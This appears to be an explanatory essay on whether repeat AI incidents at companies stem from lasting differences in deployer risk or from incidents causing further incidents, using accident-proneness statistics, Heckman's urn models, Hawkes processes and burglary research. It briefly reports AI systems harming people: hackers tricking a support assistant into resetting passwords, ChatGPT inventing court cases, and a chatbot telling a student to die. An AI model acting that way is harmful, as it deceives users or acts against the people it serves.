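# Do repeat AI incidents reflect risky deployers, or do incidents cause further incidents?

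## What repeat incidents are and why they need explaining

Public databases hold thousands of reports of AI systems harming people, and a handful of companies account for a large share of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (a catalogue of AI and algorithmic controversies) and the OECD's news-based monitor. It matched 1,901 of these incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and 140 other companies account for the rest.

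That 76% comes from the matched sample, which covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no such company. The sample therefore leaves out private firms such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. The 6,771 also include 1,706 cases of malicious use with no recorded provider or deployer of the system. The databases also depend on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies.

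Still, a company may appear in such records hundreds of times for several reasons. It may be consistently riskier than its peers, or one incident may have made the next more likely. It may also simply run more AI, seen by more people and reporters. If a company learns from its failures, though, each incident should make another less likely.

The AI Incident Database was created out of concern about repeated failures. McGregor (2021) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that AI had no collective memory of its failures, so "companies repeatedly make the same mistakes". The database was partly modeled on aviation. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still gave the goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur, which includes helping companies avoid each other's failures. McGregor's first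 example is a product manager planning a recommender system for children, who could look up how YouTube Kids came to recommend inappropriate videos and write requirements to prevent it.

### Incidents, deployers and exposure

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Definitions share the idea of an event that implicates an AI system in harm, but they disagree mainly about whether to count harm that almost happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Under the *Editorial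 and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as an incident, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. A company with many close calls but no actual harm could therefore have many incidents in the database and none under the OECD's definition.

A repeat incident is a second or later incident at the same deployer, whether or not it resembles the first. Atherton and McGregor use the narrower term "variant" only for a new incident with the same system and much the same causes and harms. A lawsuit or fine over an old event is not a repeat incident, and database editors normally add it to the existing record.

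The deployer is the organisation or professional that puts an AI system to use. The developer, or "provider" in the EU's AI Act, is the one that built it. Meta was both in April 2026, when hackers tricked its AI support assistant into resetting passwords on Instagram accounts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the deployer was a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research and presented the court with cases that did not exist. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists OpenAI as the developer in that incident. A second lawyer, in Colorado, also filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI therefore has two incidents as developer, while each lawyer has one as deployer.

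Rankings of developers therefore measure something different from rankings of deployers. In the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) had the largest shares among the ten most frequently reported developers, but almost half of all reported incidents had no known developer. The 76% figure combines the two roles. Allmendinger and colleagues attributed each incident to its deployers, split equally if there were several, and to its providers only if they could identify no deployer. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The student was a private user, and the AI Act does not treat private users as deployers, so the incident counts against Alphabet as the provider.

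Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in air-travel deaths since 1970, which is the fall per passenger mile. The raw number of deaths also depends on how much people fly. AI incident records rarely contain enough information to calculate a rate. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to record the date, the parties and the systems involved, but not how much the deployer was using the system.

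### How much repetition chance alone produces

Some deployers would have repeat incidents even if all were equally safe. Suppose 100 deployers have 100 incidents among them in a year, every deployer has the same constant incident rate, and no incident affects any other. The counts then follow the Poisson distribution, in which a deployer's chance of having exactly *k* incidents is e^(−m) m^k / k!, where *m* is the average per deployer (here, one). The table compares this distribution, the Poisson benchmark, with an invented record about as concentrated as the one in the SEC sample.

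| Incidents in the year | Deployers expected under the Poisson benchmark | Deployers in a concentrated record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 70 |
| 1 | 37 | 25 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 5 (with 15 each) |

Under the benchmark, 26 deployers have at least two incidents, and together they account for 63 of the 100. A yearly list of these "repeat offenders" would reflect only luck, and the names would change each year. But luck alone would not concentrate incidents heavily in a few deployers. The five deployers with the most incidents have about 17 under the benchmark, compared with 75 in the concentrated record.

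Statisticians usually summarize that gap by comparing the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) with the mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, but in the concentrated record the mean is 1 and the variance is 10.5. Counts that vary more across deployers than the Poisson benchmark allows are overdispersed, and statisticians often fit them with the negative binomial distribution, which is similar to the Poisson but lets the variance exceed the mean.

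Incidents in the SEC sample are far more concentrated than the benchmark predicts. The sample has 1,901 incidents, or about 13 per company. If every company had the same rate and incidents were independent, nearly every company would have between 2 and 25. Instead, the top five average about 290 each, and the other 140 average about 3. The comparison is rough because the sample includes only companies that had an incident, but correcting for that would not bring 290 near 25.

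Overdispersion shows that at least one assumption of the benchmark is false, but not which one. The rates may differ between deployers, they may change over time, or one incident may affect the next. Deployers may also have had very unequal exposure.

### Four urns, and a fifth for learning

Economists found the same puzzle in employment records, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) traces the problem back to research on accident-prone workers and presents the possible explanations as four urn models. In each model, a person regularly draws a red or black ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event happens. In the AI version, each deployer has an urn of fifty balls and draws once a month, and a red ball means an incident. The numbers below are illustrative.

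In the first scheme, all the urns are identical, with five red balls each. Every deployer has a 10% chance of an incident each month, whatever happened before. If red balls are rare and there are many draws, the totals come very close to the Poisson benchmark.

In the second scheme, the urns differ between deployers and never change. Half the deployers have one red ball and half have nine, perhaps because the second group uses AI for harder tasks or checks its output less. The average chance of an incident is still 10%, but nine in ten incidents come from the nine-red urns. A deployer that has just had an incident therefore probably has a nine-red urn, and its chance of another next month is 16.4%, compared with 9.3% for a deployer that had a quiet month. The chances differ because an incident is evidence of which urn the deployer had all along, not because it changed the deployer's risk.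 This is heterogeneity, and Heckman calls the misleading link between past and future "spurious state dependence".

In the third scheme, the urns again start out identical, but drawing a red ball changes the contents. If each deployer starts with five red balls and adds four more after an incident, its chance of another is then 9 in 54, or 16.7%. An incident might raise the risk this way if a hurried repair introduced new faults or publicity attracted people who want to break the system. The past incident then has a causal effect, which is true state dependence. Accident researchers call the positive kind "contagion", and they call heterogeneity that resembles it "apparent contagion". Heckman also describes a version in which the added balls are removed at the first black draw, so a deployer's extra risk would last only until its first month without an incident.

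An observer who saw only how often an incident in one month was followed by another in the next would have trouble telling 16.4% from 16.7%. But an outside intervention that prevented the first incident would also prevent some later ones in the third scheme, while in the second it would prevent only that one. Heckman notes that the same distinction matters in a dispute over unemployment, where a short-term policy that keeps people in work lowers long-run unemployment only if being unemployed itself does lasting damage.

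In Heckman's fourth scheme, the urns start out identical and change for reasons unrelated to the draws. After each draw, someone throws out a random portion of the balls and replaces them from a much larger urn. Similarly, a deployer's risk may change because a vendor swaps the model behind its product or because its mix of customers shifts. Past incidents still help to predict future ones, because some of the earlier conditions remain, but an incident from last month is more informative than one from three years ago. This is also heterogeneity, but it changes over time. It can easily look like contagion that fades, since incidents cluster in time in both cases.

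Heckman's four schemes do not include learning as a separate case. Learning can be modelled with an urn from which the deployer removes red balls after a red draw. If a deployer starts with 5 red balls in 50 and removes two, 3 in 48 are red, and its monthly chance of an incident falls from 10% to about 6%. This is negative state dependence, caused by changes to the deployer's system or practice. *Friedman vs Pólya* (Alves and Rosales, 2025) describes a similar urn. It contrasts Pólya's urn, which gains balls of the colour drawn, with Friedman's, which also gains balls of the opposite colour. If enough balls of the opposite colour are added, a red draw makes red less likely next time, as in the learning urn. But the learning urn does not change after a black draw, while Friedman's gains red balls, which would imply that deployers become more careless after every month without an incident.

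Several of these processes can run at once and hide one another. Suppose the deployers in the second scheme, whose urns hold either one or nine red balls, learn from incidents. After an incident, those with nine red balls remove four, and those with one remove it. The chance of an incident on the next draw is then 9.8% for deployers that have just had one and 9.3% for those that have not. In the totals this looks almost like the first scheme, where deployers are all alike and none of them learn, even though these deployers differ ninefold at the start and all improve after an incident. Heckman's own data on married women's employment also showed a mixture. Past work made current work more likely for women past the childbearing years, even after allowing for differences between women, but estimates that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect.

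In the urn model, exposure is the number of draws. Heckman's people all draw equally often, but one deployer's system may answer a thousand times as many queries as another's. Even if their urns are identical, the first deployer will have about a thousand times as many incidents, and anyone who counts only red balls will wrongly conclude that its urn is different. Uneven reporting also distorts the comparison, because incidents that no journalist notices are not counted.

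The answer determines whether a regulator should concentrate on the deployers with the longest incident records, the most recent incident, or the most incidents for the amount of AI they use. It also determines whether a database can store only totals or must keep each deployer's event history, the dated sequence of its incidents, and some measure of exposure. Finally, it determines how much credit a deployer deserves for learning when a bad year is followed by a better one.

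## Some deployers are lastingly riskier than others

Statisticians learned to measure lasting differences in risk from the accident records of munitions workers. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined the accidents of 647 women who worked on six-inch shells for five weeks during the First World War. The women did much the same work for the same length of time, so their accident counts should have been close to the Poisson benchmark if they had all been equally liable to accidents.

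| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Poisson benchmark | Negative binomial fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The women averaged 0.465 accidents each. At that average, the benchmark predicts that about 8 women would have three or more accidents, but 26 did. More women than predicted also had no accidents. The model in the last column fits much better. It gives each woman her own constant accident rate, as in Heckman's second urn scheme.

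### Deriving the negative binomial

In the deployer version of this model, a deployer's rate, λ, is the number of incidents it would average per period over many periods of equal length. Rates differ between deployers but do not change over time, and for now every deployer has the same exposure.

1. A deployer with rate λ has exactly *k* incidents in a period with the Poisson probability e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.
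2. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers that can have a long right tail. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(r−1) e^(−cλ). Here *r* is the shape and *c* = r/m, which makes the mean rate *m* and the variance of the rates m²/r. A small *r* means very unequal rates.
3. The chance that a randomly chosen deployer has *k* incidents is the average of the Poisson probability over all these rates. Multiplying the two expressions gives, apart from constants, λ^(r+k−1) e^(−(c+1)λ). This is another gamma curve, with *r* + *k* in place of *r* and *c* + 1 in place of *c*, and the area under it is Γ(r+k) / (c+1)^(r+k). The symbol Γ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
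4. Restoring the constants gives the negative binomial distribution: P(k) = [Γ(r+k) / (k! Γ(r))] × [c/(c+1)]^r × [1/(c+1)]^k.

The mean count is still *m*, but the variance is now m + m²/r. The first term is the variance due to luck, and the second is the variance due to differences between deployers. The shell workers' counts had a variance of 0.691, which is 0.226 more than their mean, so *r* is 0.465²/0.226, or 0.96. About a third of the variance came from differences between the women and two-thirds from luck.

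Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma curve because it made the algebra easy, and they acknowledged that countless other skewed curves would have met their requirements. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the exact shape of the differences. It also does not prove that there were any differences, because Irwin showed in 1941 that contagion can produce the same distribution (recounted in Haight 2001, *Accident Proneness*).

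### Forecasting the next period

If the rates do differ and last, a deployer's record helps to predict its future. The curve in step 3 describes the likely rates of a deployer that has just had *k* incidents, and its mean is the forecast for the next period:

(r + k) / (r/m + 1)

For the shell workers, the forecast for the next five weeks is 0.31 accidents after a period with none, 0.64 after one accident and 1.95 after five. A woman who has just had five accidents should therefore expect about four times the average number, but well under half as many as she had before.

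The formula is a weighted average of the deployer's own count and the general mean, with a weight of m/(m + r) on the deployer's count. For the shell workers, that weight is 0.33. Very high counts move towards the average because they usually combine a high rate with bad luck, and only the rate carries over. Moderate rates are also much more common than very high ones, so some of the women with five accidents had a moderate rate and an unlucky month. This regression to the mean happens even if nobody changes anything.

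The pull is weaker when the rates are more unequal. In the previous section's invented record of 100 deployers, the mean was 1 and the variance 10.5, so *r* is only about 0.1. A deployer with 15 incidents has a forecast of 13.7, because luck alone could hardly have produced so many.

A longer record also weakens the pull toward the group average. After *T* periods with *K* incidents in total, the forecast for the next period is (r + K) / (r/m + T). For the shell workers, a woman's own record would get half the weight after about two periods, or ten weeks.

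### Evidence that rates last

The forecasts depend on the assumption that rates persist, which we cannot test from a single set of totals. *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events* (Newbold, 1927) uses much more data, on 16,188 accidents among 8,962 workers in 39 groups. Most of the injuries were small cuts, bruises and burns. In all but one small group, more workers had either no accidents or several than chance would predict.

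For eleven groups, Newbold also compared each worker's accidents in two separate periods. The correlation was about 0.2 to 0.6 in nine groups and negligible in the other two. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 are consistent with lasting differences, because luck keeps the correlation well below 1 even if workers' rates never change. In the gamma-Poisson model, the expected correlation between two equal periods is m/(m + r), which is also the weight in the forecast. Newbold calculated the correlations that constant rates would produce in her groups, and most of the observed correlations were close to them.

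Her most telling comparison was between accidents at work and at home. In four groups at one factory, where the ambulance room also treated injuries from home, workers who had more accidents in one place tended to have more in the other, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3. Dangerous machines at work could not explain this link, but some workers' greater readiness to visit the ambulance room could partly explain it, since both counts came from there.

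Newbold cautioned that a worker's rate included any constant outside risk, such as a worse machine, as well as the worker's own tendency, and that no statistical adjustment could separate the two. She wrote that the rate did not represent "any mysteriously vague quality called accident or sickness tendency".

Newbold also warned against concluding that people are alike because their counts look random. Among 134 miners, 103 made no sickness claim in a year, 27 made one and 4 made two, exactly as the Poisson distribution predicts. She was confident that a longer record would reveal differences between the miners, which are hard to distinguish from chance when counts are this low. A year in which most AI deployers have no recorded incident, and a few have one, could likewise obscure real differences in risk.

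### What could make an AI deployer riskier

In *The Illusive Phenomena in Accident Proneness*, Webb (1955) listed the sources of a pilot's accident risk, both within the pilot, such as poor coordination, fatigue or bad training, and outside, such as unclear signals, faulty equipment or other people's mistakes. An AI deployer's risk also has several possible sources that can persist for years.

A deployer's risk depends partly on its product, since a system that gives medical advice can do more harm than one that sorts invoices. It also depends on who uses the product. A chatbot popular with children or people in distress will have more conversations in which a bad answer is dangerous, and an assistant that can reset passwords will attract hackers. Testing affects how many faults remain at launch, and a deployer that tries only typical requests will discover the rare failures through its customers.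 Staffing affects how many errors get past the deployer after launch. A law firm with no one to check the citations in AI-drafted motions will send invented cases to court more often than a firm that checks them. Deployers also differ in how much risk they will accept, so one may launch a system with a known weakness that another would fix first.

All of these can raise the chance of an incident each time someone uses the system. Heavy use raises the number of incidents without raising that chance. In *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents*, Venezian separates the two by writing a driver's expected number of accidents as the product of the opportunities for an accident per unit of time, the chance of an accident at each opportunity, and the length of the period. Differences between drivers in either of the first two can cause overdispersion.

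Suppose deployer A answers 10 million queries a month and has one incident per million, while deployer B answers 1 million and has four per million. A has 10 incidents and B has 4, so A looks worse by total incidents. But if a regulator shut down A's service and all its customers moved to B, the monthly total would rise from 14 to 44. Venezian makes the same point about drivers with many accidents. If they lose their licences, their journeys may pass to someone no safer. He estimated that differences in mileage could account for about a quarter of the variance in drivers' expected accident counts.

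The forecasting formula can account for this if *T* measures use instead of time and *m* is the average number of incidents per unit of use. It then forecasts a deployer's incidents per million queries, for example, and pulls small deployers' rates towards the average more strongly than large deployers' rates.

### How a rate became a trait of character

Greenwood and Yule's λ was the number of accidents a woman could expect, whatever the reason. Other researchers took it to describe her personality. Rodgers and Blanchard (1993), in *Accident Proneness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, trace this interpretation to an earlier report on munitions workers, published by Greenwood and Hilda Woods in 1919. The report concluded that repeated accidents under uniform conditions were "an affair of personality", although Greenwood and Woods had not studied anyone's personality.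 Later writers cited Newbold's work as proof of a psychological trait and left out her warning about working conditions.

The psychologists Eric Farmer and E. G. Chambers looked for tests that would identify accident-prone people. Their early tests of coordination and reaction had an average correlation of 0.11 with accidents, and Newbold calculated that removing the effect of luck would raise it only to 0.16. In 1939 they reported on 128 bus drivers over five years. None of the correlations between test scores and accidents was significant, but when they compared the drivers with the best and worst quarter of scores on one test, they found significant differences in three of the five years. They wrote that "accident proneness is no longer a theory but an established fact".

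By then the idea had reached politicians. Haight describes a 1938 report to the US Congress which held that a small group of drivers were "definitely accident prone" and that half of a driver's history could predict the other half. The solution seemed cheap, because the authorities would only have to find these drivers and cancel their licences. *Accident prone automobile driver*, a study of Canadian taxi drivers, linked accidents to an intolerance of authority that began in childhood. Burnham (2009) points out in *Accident Prone* that physicians never adopted accident proneness as a psychiatric syndrome. But Rodgers and Blanchard note that it gave managers an excuse to blame employees for accidents instead of sharing the responsibility.

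Much of the popular case that some drivers are lastingly worse rested on the fact that a few drivers had most of the accidents. Haight calls this "The Great Percentage Fallacy" and repeats a reply that R. L. Moore gave in 1956. Of about 6 million licensed drivers in Britain in 1952, no more than 200,000 were in injury accidents that year, so about 3% of drivers had all of the year's injury accidents. In an average hour, 25 drivers had all of that hour's injury accidents. The shorter the period, the smaller the share of drivers who have all the accidents, whatever the differences between drivers. To show that some drivers are lastingly worse, a researcher must show that those who have more accidents in one period also have more in the next.

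### The critics and the defenders

In *Accident statistics and the concept of accident-proneness*, Arbous and Kerrich (1951) criticized the inference from unequal accident counts to an accident-prone type of person. Haight reports that they praised Greenwood, Yule and Newbold but blamed Farmer and Chambers for the uncritical acceptance of proneness, and called the "accident-prone Percy" a "figment of the imagination". According to Rodgers and Blanchard, Arbous and Kerrich did not rule out that some such people exist, but warned against using proneness to explain every repeated accident.

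Webb objected that people rarely face equal risks. In his data, 17,952 US Air Force pilots had 7,288 accidents in eight years. Twenty-two pilots had five or more accidents, while chance alone would have produced only one. But when Webb compared pilots with more similar training, aircraft and exposure, the excess over chance shrank. Among training accidents, where conditions were most alike, it disappeared. Webb concluded that a pilot could have a high risk for a long time without being accident-prone. He added that commanders often gave the hardest assignments to the best pilots.

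Webb's result is strong evidence that unequal conditions explained much of the excess. It is weaker evidence that the pilots were alike, because each narrower group contained fewer accidents, which made small differences between pilots hard to detect. Newbold's miners illustrate this problem.

Defenders of proneness similarly argue that the low correlations in earlier research reflect safe drivers and short periods, which leave too few accidents to compare, rather than drivers whose risk kept changing. *Bus accident record* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2009) compared five samples of British bus drivers and found that the correlation between drivers' accident counts in different periods rose steadily with the average number of accidents per driver. It rose faster for at-fault accidents. The gamma-Poisson model also predicts that the correlation rises with the average, since m/(m + r) grows with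 *m*, the average number of accidents per driver.

Haight counts A. M. Adelstein's study of South African railway shunters among the attacks on proneness, but it also gives the defenders some support. Chance could explain the shunters' injuries over five years, but the 122 men whom Adelstein could follow for eleven years showed stronger signs of lasting differences. However, the correlations between periods were small. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have significantly more than the others over the next three, and Adelstein found no link between injuries at work and at home, although Newbold had found one.

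Overall, the evidence favours modest, lasting differences between people, which are hard to see in short records. It does not support a screening test, and Rodgers and Blanchard found no controlled study showing that psychological screening reduced accidents.

### Whether the criticism applies to organisations

The objection to judging character matters less for organisations. Munitions workers did not choose their machines and pilots did not choose their aircraft, so it was unfair to treat the resulting accidents as a sign of their character. A deployer, however, usually chooses its product, testing and staffing. If its incident rate stays higher than others' because each reviewer has too many outputs to check, the cause is both a working condition and the deployer's own decision. A regulator can ask it to hire more reviewers without deciding whether it is reckless.

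Webb's remark about the best pilots still applies. A hospital that uses AI for emergency patients may have more incidents per case than a clinic that uses it for routine check-ups, even if the hospital tests its system more thoroughly. The hospital's rate is truly higher, but it may need extra safeguards for a difficult task rather than a penalty for carelessness.

The objection about unequal exposure applies in full, because the SEC sample doesn't measure use and so cannot show whether its top five companies have high incident rates. Chance also remains a problem for most of the other companies, which average about 3 incidents each. A company with a true average of 3 will usually have between 1 and 5 incidents, so their ranking would mean little.

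Deployers should be easier to examine than personalities. An auditor can read test reports and count reviewers, while Farmer and Chambers had to infer a hidden trait from reaction times. But the old research also shows how easily a measure can appear to work. Rodgers and Blanchard describe a 1975 study in which personality tests correctly classified 86% of a group of military aviators by whether they had contributed to an accident. When the researchers repeated the exercise the following year, they found no single trait consistently linked to accidents. A risk score for AI deployers also needs a repeat test, on deployers and incidents that its designers did not use to build it.

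It is also less clear that an organisation's risk stays the same. *Accident proneness, or variable accident tendency?* (Cresswell and Froggatt, 1962) compared the usual idea of proneness to an "immutable load" chained to its owner, and its title suggests a tendency that varies instead. Venezian tested whether drivers' relative accident rates stayed constant. Data on 54,165 Californian drivers were consistent with constant rates, but data on more than two million drivers in North Carolina were not. The larger sample could detect smaller changes, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A company can change faster than a driver, since it can replace its model, staff or customers within months. An old incident record may therefore describe a company that has since changed almost completely.

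Critics objected on practical grounds that finding the riskiest people did little to reduce the total number of accidents. Cameron notes in *Accident proneness* that two decades of reviews had all found that accident-prone people contributed little to the problem, and that better machine design and safety equipment did more to reduce accidents. The same objection applies to AI when many deployers use the same model. If a chatbot invents legal cases, a court can sanction each lawyer who files them, but the developer can reduce the error for every law firm at once. There is a stronger case for focusing on particular deployers when they control the source of the fault, such as a failure to check the output, and when their incident rate stays high after accounting for how much they use AI and for luck.

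## One incident raises the chance of the next

The shell workers' accident counts fit a model in which some women were lastingly more liable to accidents than others. They fit equally well with a model in which all 647 women started with the same risk and each accident made the next more likely, perhaps because an injured hand made a woman clumsier. In this second model, a few women would have an early accident by chance, which would make further accidents more likely. After five weeks most women would still have had no accidents and a few would have had several, as in the real record. Eggenberger and Pólya derived the negative binomial distribution from contagion in 1923, three years after Greenwood and Yule derived it from unequal liability, as Coly, Yao and colleagues recount in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (2016).

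### The linear contagion model

Rockhold and Kilpatrick (1981), in *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, describe a simple model in which each episode of illness raises the chance of another. Applied to AI, it gives a deployer with *k* past incidents an incident rate of a + bk, where *a* is the rate before any incident and *b* is the amount each incident adds. All deployers have the same *a* and *b* and start the period with no incidents. The following four steps derive their totals after a period of length *T*.

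1. A deployer gets through the whole period without an incident with probability e^(−aT).
2. To have exactly one incident, it must have none until some moment, then one, and then none for the rest of the period at the higher rate a + b. Adding up the probabilities for every possible moment gives (a/b) e^(−aT) (1 − e^(−bT)).
3. The same reasoning, repeated for each further incident, gives P(k) = [Γ(a/b + k) / (k! Γ(a/b))] × e^(−aT) × (1 − e^(−bT))^k.
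4. Since e^(−aT) equals e^(−bT) raised to the power a/b, this is the negative binomial formula from the previous section. The shape *r* is now a/b, and e^(−bT) replaces c/(c+1).

The mean is (a/b)(e^(bT) − 1), and the variance is e^(bT) times the mean, so the mean of 0.465 and variance of 0.691 in the shell workers' record are enough to fit the model. With five weeks as the unit of time, *T* is 1.

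1. The variance divided by the mean is 0.691/0.465, or 1.486. This equals e^b, so *b* is the natural logarithm of 1.486, which is 0.396.
2. The mean divided by e^b − 1 is 0.465/0.486, so a/b is 0.957.
3. Multiplying the two results gives *a* = 0.957 × 0.396 = 0.379.

A woman with no accidents would then have a rate of about 0.38 accidents per five weeks, and each accident would add about 0.40, so her first would roughly double her risk. The model predicts 443 women with no accidents, 139 with one, 44 with two, 14 with three, 5 with four and 2 with more. Each of these counts is within one woman of the count predicted by unequal liability.

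The two models explain the factory's 301 accidents differently. Under the unequal-liability model, no accident caused another, while under the contagion model, about 245 would have happened anyway and earlier accidents caused the other 56.

The invented record of 100 deployers was much more concentrated, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 10.5. By the same calculation, contagion alone could produce those figures only if the baseline were 0.25 incidents a year and each incident added 2.35 to the annual rate. A deployer's first incident would then multiply its risk by more than ten. Contagion that strong is hard to believe, so when a few deployers account for most incidents, contagion is more likely to be part of the explanation than all of it.

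Another defect of the linear model, as Rockhold and Kilpatrick point out, is that its accident rate has no upper limit. In the model, the risk from an old accident never fades, so every accident goes on causing more. They consider this defect minor over short periods, but it soon becomes serious. If the shell workers had carried on for fifty weeks, the model would give them an average of 49 accidents each, compared with fewer than 5 at their original pace.

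### When the added risk fades

The Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, removes this defect by letting the added risk fade. Seismologists took it up to model aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, give its most common form, in which each event raises the rate at once by an amount α, and the increase then decays exponentially at a speed β. The rate at time *t* is

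a + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all past events.

Suppose an incident initially raises a deployer's rate by 0.5 incidents a month, and the increase halves every three weeks. Adding up the increase over all future time shows that each incident directly causes an average of 0.5 more. This average is the branching ratio, *n*, which equals α/β in the exponential form.

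The incidents that an incident causes can cause others in turn. One initial incident leads to *n* incidents directly, n² at the next step, n³ after that, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

When *n* is 0.5, each initial incident leads to an average of 2 incidents in total, including itself. The total rises to 5 when *n* is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. The deployer's long-run rate rises in the same proportion, to a/(1 − n). A small reduction in *n* therefore prevents many incidents when *n* is high, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. When *n* is 1 or more, each incident causes at least one more on average, so the expected total has no limit. This is always true of the linear contagion model, because the risk added by each incident is permanent.

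### Flags and boosts in repeat burglary

Some of the best evidence for contagion comes from burglary, where police records include addresses and dates. Criminologists call a lasting difference in risk between houses a "flag" and an increase in risk caused by the first burglary a "boost". A hidden back door is a flag, even if nobody has ever broken in. If a burglar learns the layout and comes back for the items the owner has replaced, that is a boost.

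Repeat burglaries tend to come soon after the first. Morgan's *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb* cites a study of Saskatoon, Canada, where the risk of a repeat in the first month was 12 times the expected rate. Fixed differences in risk between homes cannot easily explain such a peak.

Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, tested whether one burglary raises the chance of the next, using 50,691 burglaries over four years in Merseyside, England. He simulated burglaries among the county's 590,856 homes, with and without a boost in risk after each burglary, and compared the results with the police record. In the models without a boost, risk was either the same everywhere or varied with the area, the type of home or its security features. The best of these had a total squared error of 54,549, compared with 29,223 for the worst model with a boost and 6,725 for the best. In the best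 model, the boost faded with time and areas also differed in their underlying risk. Johnson concluded that lasting differences in risk could explain much of the concentration of burglaries, but that something like contagion was also needed to explain their timing. Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Modeling Repeat and Near-Repeat Burglary Effects*, also found evidence of a boost in Long Beach, California, where lasting differences in risk alone could not explain the intervals between repeat burglaries.

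If one burglary makes another more likely because burglars return, the same person should often commit both. Bernasco (2008), in *Them Again?*, tested this using solved burglaries in and around The Hague. Among pairs at the same address, the same offender was involved in 98% of those within a week of each other, 70% of those two to three months apart, and 31% of those further apart. Quick repeats therefore seem to come mostly from returning burglars, while many later ones come from different burglars who chose the same house independently.

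However, the police had solved only 6% of the burglaries. Bernasco warned that the solved cases were probably not typical, since police who catch a burglar usually look into similar crimes nearby. A returning burglar also doesn't prove a boost, because someone who works through one neighbourhood for a month and then leaves will produce a cluster of burglaries even if none makes the next more likely.

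### How changing risks can look like a boost

Johnson compared a boost with flags that never changed. If some places become riskier for a while, burglaries will cluster in time even without contagion, as in Heckman's fourth urn scheme. Ornstein and Hammond (2016), in *The Burglary Boost*, examined how such temporary changes in risk affect the Knox test, a standard method borrowed from research on infectious disease. The test counts pairs of burglaries that are close in both place and time, then shuffles the dates among the places many times to estimate how many close pairs would occur by chance.

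Ornstein and Hammond simulated a city in which no burglary affected any other, but the risk in a randomly chosen district rose for thirty days at a time. The test often showed significant clustering, and did so more often when the rise in risk was larger. When risk in the chosen district rose thirtyfold, pairs of burglaries within a day and two blocks of each other were almost five times as common as in the shuffled data.

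They then analysed 52,757 real burglaries in Washington, DC. They found on average about 1.1 times as many close pairs as expected when they looked at one month at a time, and about 1.4 times as many when they looked at a year at a time. A boost that lasts a week or two should give roughly the same ratio either way, but slow changes in which neighbourhoods are risky have a larger effect over a longer window. Ornstein and Hammond still believed that contagion caused part of the clustering, given what is known about repeat offenders, but they objected that the standard test exaggerates its role.

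Unmeasured differences can also inflate the estimate. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) fitted a version of the Hawkes process to 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh. The model excludes repeats at exactly the same location, so it measures spread to nearby places.

| What the model allows for | Burglaries caused directly by each one | Total per initial burglary |
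|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| Also home ownership, residents' age and race, and whether anyone lives on the block | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Also recent thefts and car thefts nearby | 0.45 | 1.8 |

The last column applies 1/(1 − n) to the unrounded estimates. Accounting for a few more features of each place reduced the apparent size of the cluster by about 43%, and adding recent thefts brought it to less than half the first estimate. In simulations where Reinhart and Greenhouse knew the true value, leaving out one risk factor added an average of 0.18 to the estimated number of further burglaries each burglary causes, and made the increase in risk seem to last longer. They suspected that even their lowest Pittsburgh estimate was too high.

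Morgan's study shows how a mixture of safe and risky places can make the risk of a repeat incident falsely appear to fade over time. He followed about 1,000 homes in one suburb for five years. After a burglary, the risk of another appeared to decline for more than two years, which is too long for a burglar's return to explain. Morgan then split the suburb into an older part and a newer part, which had less than a third of the older part's burglary rate. Neither part showed much sign of a long decline. The risky homes had tended to have their repeat burglaries early, so the homes that had not yet had one were mostly safer.

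Yet the newer, safer part had a sharp peak in repeats in the first month, while the older part had none. This looks like a boost that is easier to see where the ordinary risk is low. But the evidence is weak, because the whole suburb had only 13 repeats in the first 28 days. Many of the quick repeats were in blocks of flats, where the police record did not always identify the flat, so some may have been burglaries of two different homes.

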